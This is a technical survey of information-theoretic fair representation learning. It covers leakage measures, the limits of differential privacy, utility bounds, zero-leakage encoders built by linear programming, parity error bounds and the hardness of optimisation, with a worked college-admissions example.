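| Bottleneck with side information | penalty 1 + γ | penalty 1 | reward λ, without S |

The choice between a funnel and a bottleneck depends mainly on whether the data holder expects uses besides predicting Y, because funnels reward detail within groups and bottlenecks penalise it. Setting λ = −1 in the funnel with side information turns the reward into a penalty and gives the fairness bottleneck.

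Including Y does not always make the funnel favor the pairing encoder over the crossing encoder. Given the group, both encoders provide 0.0408 bits of information about completion. They also have the same size and leakage, so the funnel with side information and the conditional fairness bottleneck score them equally at every weight. Only the objective in the last row ranks the pairing higher. This is another example of the xor problem, in which the ordinary-looking encoder and the useless one differ only in which types they merge.

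### Zero leakage under two names

*On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* notes that privacy researchers call I(Z;S) = 0 perfect privacy, while fairness researchers call it perfect demographic parity. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) adds the condition I(Z;X) > 0, which rules out publishing a constant.

Zero leakage is equivalent to parity for every predictor that uses Z alone. Zero leakage guarantees parity by the data-processing inequality. For the converse, suppose every such predictor satisfies parity. One of them accepts a person exactly when Z = z, so the value z must be equally common in every group. This holds for every z, so Z is independent of S.

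The guarantee covers only what Z alone reveals, so it can fail when releases are combined, even if each one is perfectly private. Suppose the college publishes the pairing one year and the crossing the next, for the same people. Each release by itself leaks nothing about the group, but the two together identify a person's type, and hence the group, with certainty. A data holder who publishes more than once therefore has to limit what all the releases leak together.

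### What an average can hide

Privacy and parity match exactly only at zero leakage. Machado de Freitas and Geiger say they do not claim a strict privacy guarantee, and Razeghi and colleagues mostly write "obfuscation" instead of "privacy". Their caution is justified because mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are fully exposed, as with the small subgroup at the end of the previous section.

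In a population of 10,000 people split evenly between groups A and B, ten members of group A share a rare feature that nobody else has. One encoder releases only a flag for that feature. Anyone who sees the flag knows the person's group for certain, yet I(Z;S) is only 0.001 bits because just one person in a thousand carries the flag. Another encoder gives everybody a random label that matches their true group 51.9% of the time. It also leaks 0.001 bits, but someone who sees a label can be only 51.9% sure of that person's group.

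Researchers have proposed measures that are stricter than mutual information. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can raise the chance of guessing a secret correctly. The secret can be S itself or anything that depends on Z only through S. The definition ranges over infinitely many secrets, but for discrete data it reduces to a short formula:

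log Σ_z max_s P(Z = z | S = s).

Maximal leakage is never smaller than I(Z;S) and can be larger by any factor. Issa and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Smith in which the secret is a random 128-bit key. One system reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise outputs a fixed value, while another always reveals the first 17 bits. The first system seems slightly safer when measured by mutual information, at about 16.2 bits against 17. But an attacker can guess the whole key with probability at least 1/8 from the first system's output, compared with 2⁻¹¹¹ from the second's.

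Maximal leakage still averages over the released values. Issa and colleagues accept this deliberately, since they assume that the designer can tolerate a revealing event if it is rare enough. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, drop that assumption and measure each released value separately. The point-wise maximal leakage of z is

log max_s P(S = s | Z = z) / P(S = s).

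*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) draws the same distinction between the two measures. A designer can then cap the leakage of every value that might appear. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) calls this requirement the almost-sure guarantee.

| Measure | Rare flag | Weak label for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
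| Maximal leakage | 0.003 bits | 0.053 bits |
| Point-wise maximal leakage, worst value | 1 bit | 0.053 bits |
| Largest demographic-parity gap | 0.2 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points |

The last two rows rank the two encoders in opposite order. The flag exposes ten people completely, but a decision based on it can affect only 0.2% of group A. A decision that follows the weak label accepts 51.9% of one group and 48.1% of the other, although the label exposes nobody. With two groups, maximal leakage equals log(1 + g), where g is the largest parity gap that any decision based on Z can produce. An average measure is therefore reasonable if the aim is equal acceptance rates, but a data holder who has promised to protect each person needs a point-wise limit.

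Point-wise maximal leakage has a blind spot of its own, since it registers only increases in probability. If 10% of people belong to a minority and some value of Z proves that a person is not one of them, the recipient is certain, but the measure for that value is only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Calmon and Fawaz's "information privacy" closes this gap by limiting the ratio on both sides:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(S = s | Z = z) / P(S = s) ≤ e^ε.

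They call the definition unwieldy, though it states quite directly that seeing Z should hardly change anyone's belief about S.

Point-wise limits have since reached fair representations. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* maximises I(Z;Y) while requiring, for every z,

Σ_s (P(s|z) − P(s))² / P(s) ≤ ε².

The sum is 1 for the rare flag and 0.0014 for the weak label, so a limit of ε = 0.1 allows the label but not the flag.

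The limit can also differ from one released value to another. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) gives the example of a medical report with four possible values, "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" and "critical", and stricter limits on the last two. When all the limits are small and the matrix P(S|X) is invertible, the best solution to the paper's approximate problem uses only the two values with the loosest limits. "Critical" would then never appear in a report, and a hospital that needs that category would have to add a requirement that it be used.

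### Why differential privacy does not hide the group

Differential privacy is the most widely used formal standard of privacy, and it protects something different. It compares two databases that differ in one person's record. A release satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set B of possible outputs,

P(output in B | first database) ≤ e^ε · P(output in B | second database).

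A small ε means nobody can tell much from the output about whether a particular record was in the database or what it contained. But a recipient can still learn a general fact, such as which purchases are typical of women, and use it to guess the sex of anyone whose purchases they can see.

For fair representations, this means that training an encoder with differential privacy protects the people in the training data but does not hide the group of the next person it encodes. For example, an encoder that copies its input, Z = X, does not depend on any training record, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. Its output still reveals the group exactly as well as X does.

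Correlated records cause a separate problem. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an example in which the number of cancer patients in a database is always 10,000 times the value of Bob's sensitive attribute. Adding random noise of typical size 10 to the count satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1, but anyone can still recover Bob's attribute by dividing the published count by 10,000 and rounding.

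The weakness extends beyond this contrived example. Calmon and Fawaz prove that for any ε, however small, a differentially private release can leak any number of bits on average if the records are suitably correlated. Their proof uses a count that can take only widely spaced values, so rounding to the nearest possible value removes the noise. With ε = 0.1 and 1,024 possible counts spaced 100 apart, their bound gives a leakage of at least 8.9 bits. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund show that when the entries of a database are independent, ε-differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the point-wise maximal leakage of every entry to ε. They also show that a differentially private release can come arbitrarily close to publishing an entry unaltered if the entries are correlated.

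The features of one person are correlated in this way because group membership influences many of them. Suppose a file holds yes-or-no features that each indicate the right group 54% of the time and are independent within each group. The holder adds noise to each feature separately with ε = 1, which means reporting the true answer 73% of the time. Each released feature then indicates the right group only 51.8% of the time, but a majority vote over 400 of them is right 77% of the time, and over 4,000 about 99%. The noise hides individual answers, but it averages out across many features and leaves the group's influence detectable.

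### Local differential privacy as a cap on leakage

Noise can hide the group if the guarantee covers the whole record at once. Local differential privacy requires that for any two possible inputs x and x′ and every set B,

P(Z in B | X = x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z in B | X = x′).

Xie and colleagues brought this condition into fair representation learning. Averaging it over x′ gives P(z) ≥ e^(−ε) P(z|x), so the logarithm of P(z|x)/P(z) is never more than ε. The average of that logarithm is I(Z;X), which is therefore at most ε nats. The identity from earlier in this section then gives

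I(Z;S) ≤ ε − I(Z;X|S).

Xie and colleagues maximise I(Z;X|S), subject to a minimum for I(Z;Y), rather than minimising leakage directly. The noise already limits how much information Z can carry, so filling Z with detail about differences within groups leaves less room for information about the group itself. A neural network turns X into a vector of d numbers. The method clips each number to lie between −t and t, then adds Laplace noise with scale 2td/ε. The guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, even halfway through training.

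The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on ε. Xie and colleagues tested the method on census, criminal-justice and school records with values of ε up to 1,000. Sex carries at most 0.693 nats of information, so when ε is in the hundreds, the cap on I(Z;X) places no useful limit on how much Z reveals about sex. Any concealment at those settings must come from the training. A small ε does protect every released value. The condition on x and x′ also holds for the two groups, because P(z|s) is an average of P(z|x). If the groups are equally large, no recipient can therefore guess the group correctly more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

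The same limit applies to everything else in the record, so I(Z;Y) is also at most ε, and at ε = 0 the representation is useless. Xie and colleagues argue that setting ε equal to the required I(Z;Y) gives the best possible trade-off, but no encoder can reach I(Z;Y) = ε for any ε above zero. Such an encoder would need I(Z;X) = ε, and hence P(z|x) = e^ε P(z) for every x, which is impossible because P(z) is the average of P(z|x).

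In the college example, the pairing encoder hides the group completely without any noise. Randomising its output with ε = 1 reduces the information about completion from 0.0393 bits to 0.0083, but also makes it harder to tell whether a person is one of the stronger or weaker types. The added privacy is worth this loss of information if the whole record is sensitive, but not if only the group needs to be hidden.

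## What can be achieved at best: limits to compute before training

The joint distribution of the features X, the protected attribute S and the outcome Y limits what an encoder can achieve, whatever its training objective. If X predicts Y mostly by revealing S, no training method can produce a representation that both hides S and predicts Y well. A data holder can compute several such limits from this distribution before training.

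### A ceiling on utility

Suppose the leakage I(Z;S) may be at most ε. Z carries at least as much information about S and Y together as about Y alone, so the chain rule gives

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S,Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S).

The first term on the right is at most ε. Within each group Z still depends on Y only through X, so the data-processing inequality limits the second term to I(X;Y|S). Hence

I(Z;Y) ≤ ε + I(X;Y|S).

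I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) either, so the lower of the two limits applies. In the college example, the limit is 0.0408 bits at zero leakage. It increases by the same amount as ε until ε = 0.0097, where it reaches I(X;Y) = 0.0505 bits.

A data holder can estimate I(X;Y|S) with two ordinary models, one that predicts Y from S alone and one that predicts Y from both X and S. The estimate is the first model's average log loss on new data minus the second's. It is only a guide, because an imperfect second model makes it too low.

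The ceiling is usually a little too generous. For an encoder with zero leakage, the shortfall is

I(X;Y|S) − I(Z;Y) = [I(X;Y|S) − I(Z;Y|S)] + I(Z;S|Y).

The bracket is the within-group information about Y that the encoder discards, and the last term is its violation of equalized odds. An encoder with zero leakage can therefore reach the ceiling only if it satisfies equalized odds as well. For a yes-or-no outcome this is impossible when the base rates differ, unless the ceiling is itself zero. (A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.) With base rates q_A and q_B, equalized odds implies

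P(z|S=A) − P(z|S=B) = (q_A − q_B) [P(z|Y=1) − P(z|Y=0)].

Zero leakage makes the left side zero for every z, so Z must be independent of Y and therefore useless.

### When perfect independence leaves something to release

The ceiling can also be far too generous, because it does not show whether any useful encoder with zero leakage exists. Linear algebra answers that question. Write P(S|X) as a matrix with one column for each value of X, holding the group probabilities for that value. Seeing Z = z changes the recipient's beliefs about X from P(X) to P(X|Z=z). Let a be the difference between the two. Under the Markov condition, beliefs about S then change by P(S|X)a, so zero leakage requires

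P(S|X)a = 0

for every released value. The vectors that satisfy this equation make up the null space of the matrix.

Conversely, any nonzero vector a in the null space yields an encoder. Each column of P(S|X) sums to one, so the entries of a must sum to zero, and adding a multiple of a to P(X) only moves probability between values of X. For a small enough θ, both P(X) + θa and P(X) − θa are valid distributions, and their average is P(X). An encoder can therefore output Z = 1 and Z = 0 equally often, with X following the first distribution when Z = 1 and the second when Z = 0. Learning Z then doesn't change the probabilities of S. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) states that a release can be independent of S and still informative about X exactly when the null space contains a nonzero vector, which is always the case if X has more possible values than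 S.

A release that is informative about X may still be useless for predicting Y. For a release to help predict Y, some vector a in the null space must also satisfy P(Y|X)a ≠ 0. In the college example, moving probability from type 2 to type 1 leaves the group balance unchanged and raises the completion rate, so a useful encoder exists. In *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-off under a Rate Constraint*, Sreekumar and Gündüz also require a to be orthogonal to every vector in the null space of P(Y|X). This stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary, since they find a useful encoder for a distribution that violates it, the four-type distribution behind the college example. Zhong and colleagues repeat the condition as a standing assumption.

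When P(S|X) is invertible, its null space contains only zero, and Zamani and colleagues point out that zero leakage then forces zero utility. For example, suppose X records only whether a borrower lives in the north or the south of a city, with half the borrowers in each. Group A makes up 60% of borrowers in the north and 40% in the south. In the north, 90% of borrowers repay, compared with 80% in the south. Any signal that shifts beliefs about the neighbourhood also shifts beliefs about the group, so a Z with zero leakage is useless for predicting repayment. If repayment depends on neighbourhood alone, the ceiling is 0.0138 bits, although the true maximum is zero.

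With continuous data, an informative encoder can have zero leakage in some cases but not in others. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if X and S are single numbers with a correlated bivariate normal distribution, no informative encoder that sees only X has zero leakage. Given Z = z, the distribution of S is the distribution of X, rescaled and blurred by normal noise. A Fourier transform can undo that blurring, so two values of Z that imply the same distribution of S must also imply the same distribution of X. An encoder that also sees S can achieve zero leakage by subtracting from X the part that S predicts. A second feature can make this possible too, because with jointly normal data some linear combination of the two features is uncorrelated with S and therefore independent of it.

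In another of their examples, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 2 in the other. The digits after the decimal point have the same distribution in both groups, so an encoder can release any number of them without revealing anything about S. It has to withhold only whether X is above 1.

### Finding the best independent encoder

With no limit on the size of Z, finding the best encoder with zero leakage is a linear programme, which means optimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. This is surprising at first, because mutual information is not linear in the encoder. The method is to describe an encoder by the beliefs it produces instead of by P(Z|X). Each released value z has a probability P(z) and leads to a distribution P(X|Z=z), and these distributions must average to P(X). The utility is

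I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − Σ_z P(z) H(Y|Z=z).

With zero leakage, every P(X|Z=z) must lie in the set of distributions x that satisfy P(S|X)x = P(S). This set has flat sides and a finite number of corners. Any point in it is a weighted average of corners, so an encoder can replace one released value with several, one for each corner in the average. Because entropy is concave, this split never increases the average uncertainty about Y. The encoder therefore only needs to use corners, and once their entropies are computed, the only unknowns are the weights P(z), which enter the problem linearly.

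In the college example, zero leakage means that a person with any given released value is equally likely to be in group A or group B. The corners are the four distributions that put 50% on one type from group A and 50% on one type from group B.

| Corner | Completion rate | Uncertainty about Y (bits) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.9341 | ½ − t |
| Types 1 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.8113 | t |
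| Types 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.8113 | t |
| Types 2 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.6098 | ½ − t |

Each type makes up a quarter of the population, which leaves one free number, t, between 0 and ½. The average uncertainty is 0.7720 + 0.0787t, so t = 0 is best. This is the pairing encoder, and its utility is 0.8113 − 0.7720 = 0.0393 bits. No encoder that takes only X as input can do better with zero leakage. The pairing encoder's utility is 0.0015 bits below the ceiling, entirely because of the equalized-odds term, and 0.0112 bits below that of the raw data. Setting t = ½ gives the crossing encoder, which has zero utility.

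The pairing happens to be deterministic, but the best encoder often has to be random. Rassouli and Gündüz work through a case in which X has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the chance of belonging to the first group is 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. No way of merging these values gives zero leakage, apart from merging all of them. Their programme finds an encoder with three outputs:

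| Value of X | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 6% | 0 |
| Second | 91% | 0 | 9% |
| Third | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A recipient who sees the output can guess X correctly 72% of the time instead of 50%, and learns nothing about the group. The encoder keeps 0.915 bits of the 1.75 in X. (The paper prints 0.9063, but its weights give 0.9153.) The upper bound, H(X|S), is 1.62 bits in this case, well above what any encoder can achieve without revealing something about the group.

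The number of corners limits the method. If X has n values and P(S|X) has rank k, there can be up to n-choose-k corners. With 100 values, that is 4,950 corners for two groups and about 75 million for five.

The argument also fails under a compression limit, because splitting a released value into corners increases I(Z;X). Zhong and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest I(Z;X) among the encoders with the highest utility. That utility is still achievable if the limit is at or above the critical size, which is 1 bit in the college example. Finding the best encoder under a tighter limit requires an iterative solver.

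Some leakage limits preserve the corner structure. *On Privacy Mechanism Design Under a Bounded α-Lift Leakage Constraint with χ²-Utility* (2026) limits the leakage from each released value separately. Each value therefore still has its own convex set of permitted beliefs, and the same splitting argument holds exactly. The best encoder never needs more released values than X has possible values.

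### What a little leakage buys

When zero leakage means zero utility, as with the two neighbourhoods, the useful quantity is the utility gained per bit of leakage. Sreekumar and Gündüz give the exact rate as leakage approaches zero. It is the largest value, over all distributions q on X, of

D(q_Y ‖ p_Y) / D(q_S ‖ p_S).

Here p_Y and p_S are the distributions of the outcome and the group in the population, and q_Y and q_S are what they would be if X followed q. The relative entropy D(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p) measures how far q is from p.

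The formula describes an encoder that releases a flag with tiny probability τ and otherwise outputs nothing. If the people who receive the flag have distribution q, the utility is about τ·D(q_Y ‖ p_Y) and the leakage is about τ·D(q_S ‖ p_S). In the neighbourhood example, the best choice is to flag a few northern borrowers, which gives 0.54 bits about repayment for each bit leaked about the group. When a useful encoder with zero leakage exists, this rate is infinite.

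The solution is somewhat uncomfortable for a fairness method, because it concentrates the leakage on a few people. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* rules this out by limiting every released value, and gives an approximation for small limits. When ε is small, P(S|z) lies close to P(S), and inverting P(S|X) converts this small change in beliefs about S into a small change in beliefs about X and then about Y. A second-order expansion of the logarithm turns mutual information into a squared length:

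I(Z;Y) ≈ ½ε² Σ_z P(z) ‖W L_z‖².

The vector L_z is the rescaled change in beliefs about S, with length at most one. The matrix W is the product of P(Y|X) and the inverse of P(S|X), rescaled by the square roots of the outcome and group probabilities. The best L_z lies along the direction that W stretches most among those that keep total probability at one. Standard software finds this direction by singular value decomposition. If the resulting encoder exceeds a compression limit, shrinking L_z until it meets the limit still gives a valid encoder.

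For the two neighbourhoods, the squared stretch is 0.49. The leakage under this limit is about ½ε², so each bit of leakage yields 0.49 bits of utility, about a tenth less than the 0.54 bits possible when the rare flag is permitted.

The derivation requires an invertible P(S|X), so X can have only as many values as there are groups. This is a severe restriction because real records can take far more values. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* uses the same approximation and requires X, S and Y to have the same number of values. Both papers leave the general case to future work.

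### Encoders that see the outcome

Another group of results gives much higher figures, because the encoder is given more than X. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) finds that, in general, a release mechanism given only the sensitive data can achieve no more than one given only the useful data, which can achieve no more than one given both.

*On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) lets the encoder use S, X and Y. It builds on the functional representation lemma, which states that for any S and Y there is a variable Z, independent of S, such that Z and S together determine Y.

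The college example shows how to construct such a Z. Rank the students within each group, placing those who finished the course first and otherwise ordering them at random. Then release only whether a student is in the top 20% of their group, the next 10% or the remaining 70%. Each band holds the same share of both groups, so leakage is zero. Everyone in the top band finished and nobody in the bottom band did. In the middle band, all the members of group A finished and none of group B. Only that tenth of the population leaves any doubt about Y, so

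I(Z;Y) = 0.8113 − 0.1 = 0.7113 bits.

This is about 18 times what the pairing encoder achieves, but only because the encoder here takes the outcome as an input. A college can use it to publish past results, but not to encode a new applicant, whose outcome isn't known yet.

The 2024 paper's upper limit on utility is H(Y|S), or 0.8016 bits here. In their 2025 paper, Zamani and colleagues add another upper limit,

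H(Y) + Σ_y ∫₀¹ F_y(m) log F_y(m) dm,

where F_y(m) is the share of people whose group has a probability of at least m for outcome y. For the college this equals 0.7113 bits, so the ranking encoder is optimal.

Both papers also guarantee a minimum utility. The 2024 version, which uses a stronger form of the lemma, is

H(Y|X,S) − log(I(X,S;Y) + 1) − 4,

and the 2025 version replaces the last two terms by −log(I(X,S;Y) + 5.51) − 1.06. With a yes-or-no outcome, H(Y|X,S) is at most 1 bit and both guarantees are negative, so they promise nothing. They become informative only when Y is a detailed record with many bits of uncertainty.

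Another guarantee in the 2024 paper is exact when Y determines S and the compression limit is at least H(X|S). The best utility is then H(Y|S). For tighter limits, the construction sometimes releases a constant instead of a code for X, which lowers I(Z;X) in proportion.

### How many errors parity forces

Bits of utility mean little to someone who has to make a yes-or-no decision. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, state a limit in terms of errors. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups satisfy

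Err_A + Err_B ≥ |q_A − q_B|.

To prove this, let p be the acceptance rate, which parity makes the same in both groups. In group A, p can differ from q_A, the share of people with Y = 1, only because of people whose outcome the predictor gets wrong, so |p − q_A| ≤ Err_A. Likewise, |p − q_B| ≤ Err_B. By the triangle inequality, |q_A − q_B| ≤ |q_A − p| + |p − q_B| ≤ Err_A + Err_B.

If the acceptance rates differ by δ, the same argument gives

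Err_A + Err_B ≥ |q_A − q_B| − δ.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, in which δ is the largest parity gap that any decision based on Z could produce. The bound holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, and no bound that depends only on base rates can be tighter. For example, if Y and S are the same bit, the base rates are 0 and 1, and a predictor that accepts everyone is always right in one group and always wrong in the other.

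At least one group must therefore have an error rate of |q_A − q_B|/2 or more. The bound does not identify which group, and it does not depend on group sizes, so a predictor can have a low overall error rate while making nearly all its mistakes on a small minority.

For the college, the base rates are 0.3 and 0.2, so under parity the error rates must sum to at least 0.1. This bound is very loose here because it measures the loss compared with a perfect predictor, and X does not allow perfect prediction. Every type has less than an even chance of finishing, so the most accurate rule is to predict that no one will finish. This rule has error rates of 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, and it satisfies parity. Requiring parity therefore does not reduce accuracy, even though requiring zero leakage loses 0.0112 bits of information.

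The same caution applies to Zhao and Gordon's experiment. They used the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. They trained an ordinary neural network, then added a second network that predicted sex from the first network's representation, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate.

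| Weight on the penalty | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Zhao and Gordon describe these results as consistent with the theory, and they are. But even the ordinary network's errors sum to more than 0.197, so the theorem does not require any of the increase. Most of the parity gap disappeared with an increase of 0.02 in summed error. At the highest weight, the error jumped with almost no further gain in parity, which suggests a problem with the training rather than an unavoidable limit.

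The difference between the two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the unavoidable noise in both groups, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Removing group information reduces only the distance between the representations. In the experiment, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without the penalty to 0.112 at the highest penalty weight.

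### The price of equalized odds

The cost of equalized odds needs a separate calculation. In the college example the corner method works again, because the requirement

P(z|Y=y, S=A) = P(z|Y=y, S=B)

is linear in the encoder's probabilities. The best encoder always outputs "high" for type 1 and never for type 2. It outputs "high" with probability 6/7 for type 3 and 2/21 for type 4. Two thirds of those who would finish then receive "high" in both groups, as do three sevenths of those who would not.

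| Requirement | Leakage (bits) | About S, given Y (bits) | Best utility (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9903 | 0.0505 |
| Zero leakage | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0393 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0311 |

Exact equalized odds reduces the achievable utility more than the other standard does here, but allowing a violation of only 0.0015 bits raises it from 0.0311 to at least 0.0393 bits.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* studies the curve of the highest utility, I(Ŷ;Y), for each permitted violation of separation, I(Ŷ;S|Y), when predictors may use S as well as X. Choosing at random between two predictors, and revealing which one was used, achieves any weighted average of their utilities and violations. The curve for randomised predictors is therefore concave, and mixing two deterministic predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on it. The choice must be revealed because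 hiding it can lower the utility below the average.

Because utility is a concave function of the violation, each further equal reduction in the violation loses at least as much utility as the one before. In experiments on the UCI Bank data, which has about 45,000 records, almost all the utility was available at a very small violation, but enforcing exact equalized odds reduced utility substantially.

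The paper also proves that a trade-off is unavoidable if X and S are independent given Y and, roughly, every outcome occurs in every group. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds does no better than the best predictor that ignores S. The proof shows that fixing the S input at a single value for everyone leaves the joint distribution of prediction and outcome unchanged. But the first condition, as noted earlier, already makes every encoder that sees only X satisfy equalized odds. The theorem therefore concerns the accuracy lost by giving up the benefit of S as an input, and has little bearing on the accuracy lost by removing traces of S from X.

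### Whether the loss is real

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, turn the idea of a trade-off into a general objection to fair representations. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept:

I(S; Z_ordinary) > I(S; Z_fair) = 0 in the training data.

They call it harmless if it keeps everything in X that helps to predict the outcome when the model is in use:

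I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y;X) in the test data.

If the training and test data come from the same distribution, no representation can be both effective (removing the features that reveal the group) and harmless (losing no information about Y). The proof divides a medical image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the group. It rests on the assumption that ordinary training keeps only what helps to predict Y. Any group features that training keeps must therefore add information about Y beyond what the disease features provide. Removing them loses that information, in the test data as well as the training data. The pairing encoder, for example, is effective but not harmless, because it loses 0.0112 bits of information about Y.

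The assumption about ordinary training describes a model with unlimited data. A real network may also retain group information that doesn't improve its predictions, and removing it could be harmless. Still, the result fits several benchmark studies that Jones and Glocker cite, in which fair representations did not consistently improve on ordinary training when training and test data were alike.

This objection and the bounds all treat the recorded Y as correct, so the reply that McNamara and colleagues report in defence of parity applies to them too. Suppose types 3 and 4 really finish at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, like types 1 and 2, but for every hundred students in group B the college's records list ten finishers as dropouts. The recorded rates are then 0.3 and 0.1, as before. Measured against the true outcomes, the full type and the pairing both carry 0.0349 bits, so the pairing loses nothing.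 The apparent loss of 0.0112 bits came from the encoder discarding an error in the records. Zhao and Gordon's bound falls from 0.1 to zero, because the true base rates are equal.

Jones and Glocker accept this point. In their account, the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without the unfair influences, even if no such data exist. One such influence is mislabelling, as in their example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others. Another is unequal access to healthcare, which can make a disease more common in one group even when every label is correct.

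One of their experiments suggests why hiding the group might help. For each of eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a patient attribute, they relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the group was hard to recognise from the images, as with sex in photographs of the retina. Where the group was easy to recognise, as in chest X-rays, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. A model must be able to tell who belongs to a group before it can apply a biased labelling rule to that group alone. The experiment supports the reply only indirectly, because it did not test fair representations.

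Anyone who makes this reply also has to check how the college recorded who finished. Jones and Glocker stress that opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. The college's table of recorded rates is the same whether group B really finishes less often or the records miss ten finishers in a hundred, so the table alone can't settle which is true.

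## Computing the encoder when the distribution is known: non-convexity and convergent algorithms

The linear programme from the previous section no longer works once the designer limits the size of Z or allows some average leakage. The designer then needs an iterative solver. The solver takes the joint distribution of X, S and Y as a known table. It starts from some encoder and adjusts the probabilities P(z|x) step by step. The basic problem is to minimise

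I(Z;S) − β I(Z;Y),

where β is the number of bits of leakage that the designer would accept for one more bit about the outcome. Setting Y = X gives the privacy funnel, on which researchers have tested most of these solvers.

### Why the problem is hard

For a fixed data distribution, P(z|s) = Σ_x P(z|x) P(x|s) is linear in the encoder P(z|x), and the leakage I(Z;S) is convex in P(z|s). Leakage is therefore convex in the encoder, and so is I(Z;Y), for the same reason. The objective is one convex function minus another, so it can have many local minima. This makes it harder to minimise than a convex function, for which every local minimum is global.

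The college example proves that the objective is not convex for any β above zero. The pairing encoder leaks nothing and keeps 0.0393 bits about completion, so it scores −0.0393β. Swapping the labels "high" and "low" gives a second encoder with the same score. Their average assigns each label half the time for every type, so it is a constant encoder and scores zero. A convex function could be no higher than −0.0393β at that midpoint. The problem is still not convex if the weight is replaced with the limit I(Z;Y) ≥ 0.0393, because both encoders satisfy the limit but their average does not.

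The average fails because the label does not show which of the two encoders produced it. Revealing the choice would allow any compromise between two good encoders, as with the randomised predictors in the previous section, but the designer would still have to find those encoders.

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, prove that computing the funnel's optimum is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Getting within 1/(4n²) bits of the optimum, where n is the number of values of X, is also NP-hard, and so is solving the weighted form for any fixed rational β between 0 and 1. The general problem is at least as hard because it includes the funnel as a special case.

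The proof uses the bound

I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;X) − H(X|S),

which holds with equality exactly when Z and S together determine X. Bruno and Vaccaro start from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains a clique of k points that are all linked to one another. They let X be a random link in an enlarged version of the network. S either identifies the link or narrows it down to two links that cannot belong to the same clique. If each value of Z confines X to the links of one clique, S settles the rest and the encoder meets the bound. A larger clique allows a coarser Z. The bound is therefore achievable at a lower I(Z;X) when a clique of size k exists, and the funnel's optimum reveals whether it does.

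In this construction S has more than n²/2 possible values, so the proof does not show whether the problem is still hard for an attribute with two or three values, such as sex. It is still a good reason not to expect a fast solver that always finds the best encoder.

### Stalling at a constant encoder

Many solvers follow the slope of the objective. For leakage, the slope with respect to one encoder probability is

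P(x) Σ_s P(s|x) log [P(z|s) / P(z)],

and the slope of I(Z;Y) has the same form, with y in place of s. If the encoder ignores X, then P(z|s) and P(z|y) both equal P(z), and every logarithm is zero. Every constant encoder that uses all its labels is therefore a stationary point, whatever the data and whatever the value of β. The crossing encoder, which merges types 1 and 4 and types 2 and 3, is also stationary in the college example, because its labels say nothing about either group or completion.

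A solver that starts at such a point never moves, and one that starts nearby moves slowly. Suppose an encoder outputs "high" for 51% of types 1 and 3 and for 49% of types 2 and 4. This encoder is 2% of the way from the constant encoder to the pairing but has only 0.04% of the pairing's score, because information near a constant encoder grows with the square of the distance from it. A solver that stops when improvements become small may stop here.

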